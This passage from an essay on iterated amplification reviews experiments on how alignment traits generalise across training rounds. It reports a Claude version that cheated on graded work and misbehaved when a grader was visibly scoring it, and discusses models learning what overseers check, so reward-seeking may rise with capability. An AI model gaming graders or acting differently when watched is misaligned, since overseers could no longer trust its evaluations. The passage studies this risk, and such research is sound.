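Such habits don't always spread to everything a model does. According to *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks it could find, and the model readily cheated on graded work. It was no worse than the ordinary model when someone asked it to help with terrorism or tried to persuade it to escape. But it would do these things if a prompt said that a grader was scoring it and the grader was clearly visible. In iterated amplification, the helpers would do graded work for much of their training, so confining the bad behavior to graded work would do little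 to reassure Christiano.

Reinforcement learning can also strengthen good traits. OpenAI trained models on realistic situations that called for truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk and corrigibility. These models were compared with one trained using the same amount of compute, and they did better on more than 80% of the 50-plus other tests of alignment and beneficial behaviour.

### Rounds in which capability grows

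In Christiano's induction, each model is more capable than the last, and a team more capable than the new model checks it. None of these experiments reproduces that arrangement. Roe and colleagues retrained the same models for up to 20 rounds without trying to make them more capable, and no overseer corrected them. Konig and colleagues ran a single round with a teacher and student of equal size. OpenAI trained o3 to be more capable, but no team built from o3's earlier versions supervised it.

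Growing capability could help or hurt alignment. An overseer that improves along with the model might notice a fault that a fixed grader would keep rewarding. But a more capable model can also work out more accurately what its overseer checks, which is one reason Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase. The tasks would also change. Roe and colleagues measured each trait with the same 12 questions in every round, while Armstrong's objection is about tasks that no earlier model in the chain has attempted.
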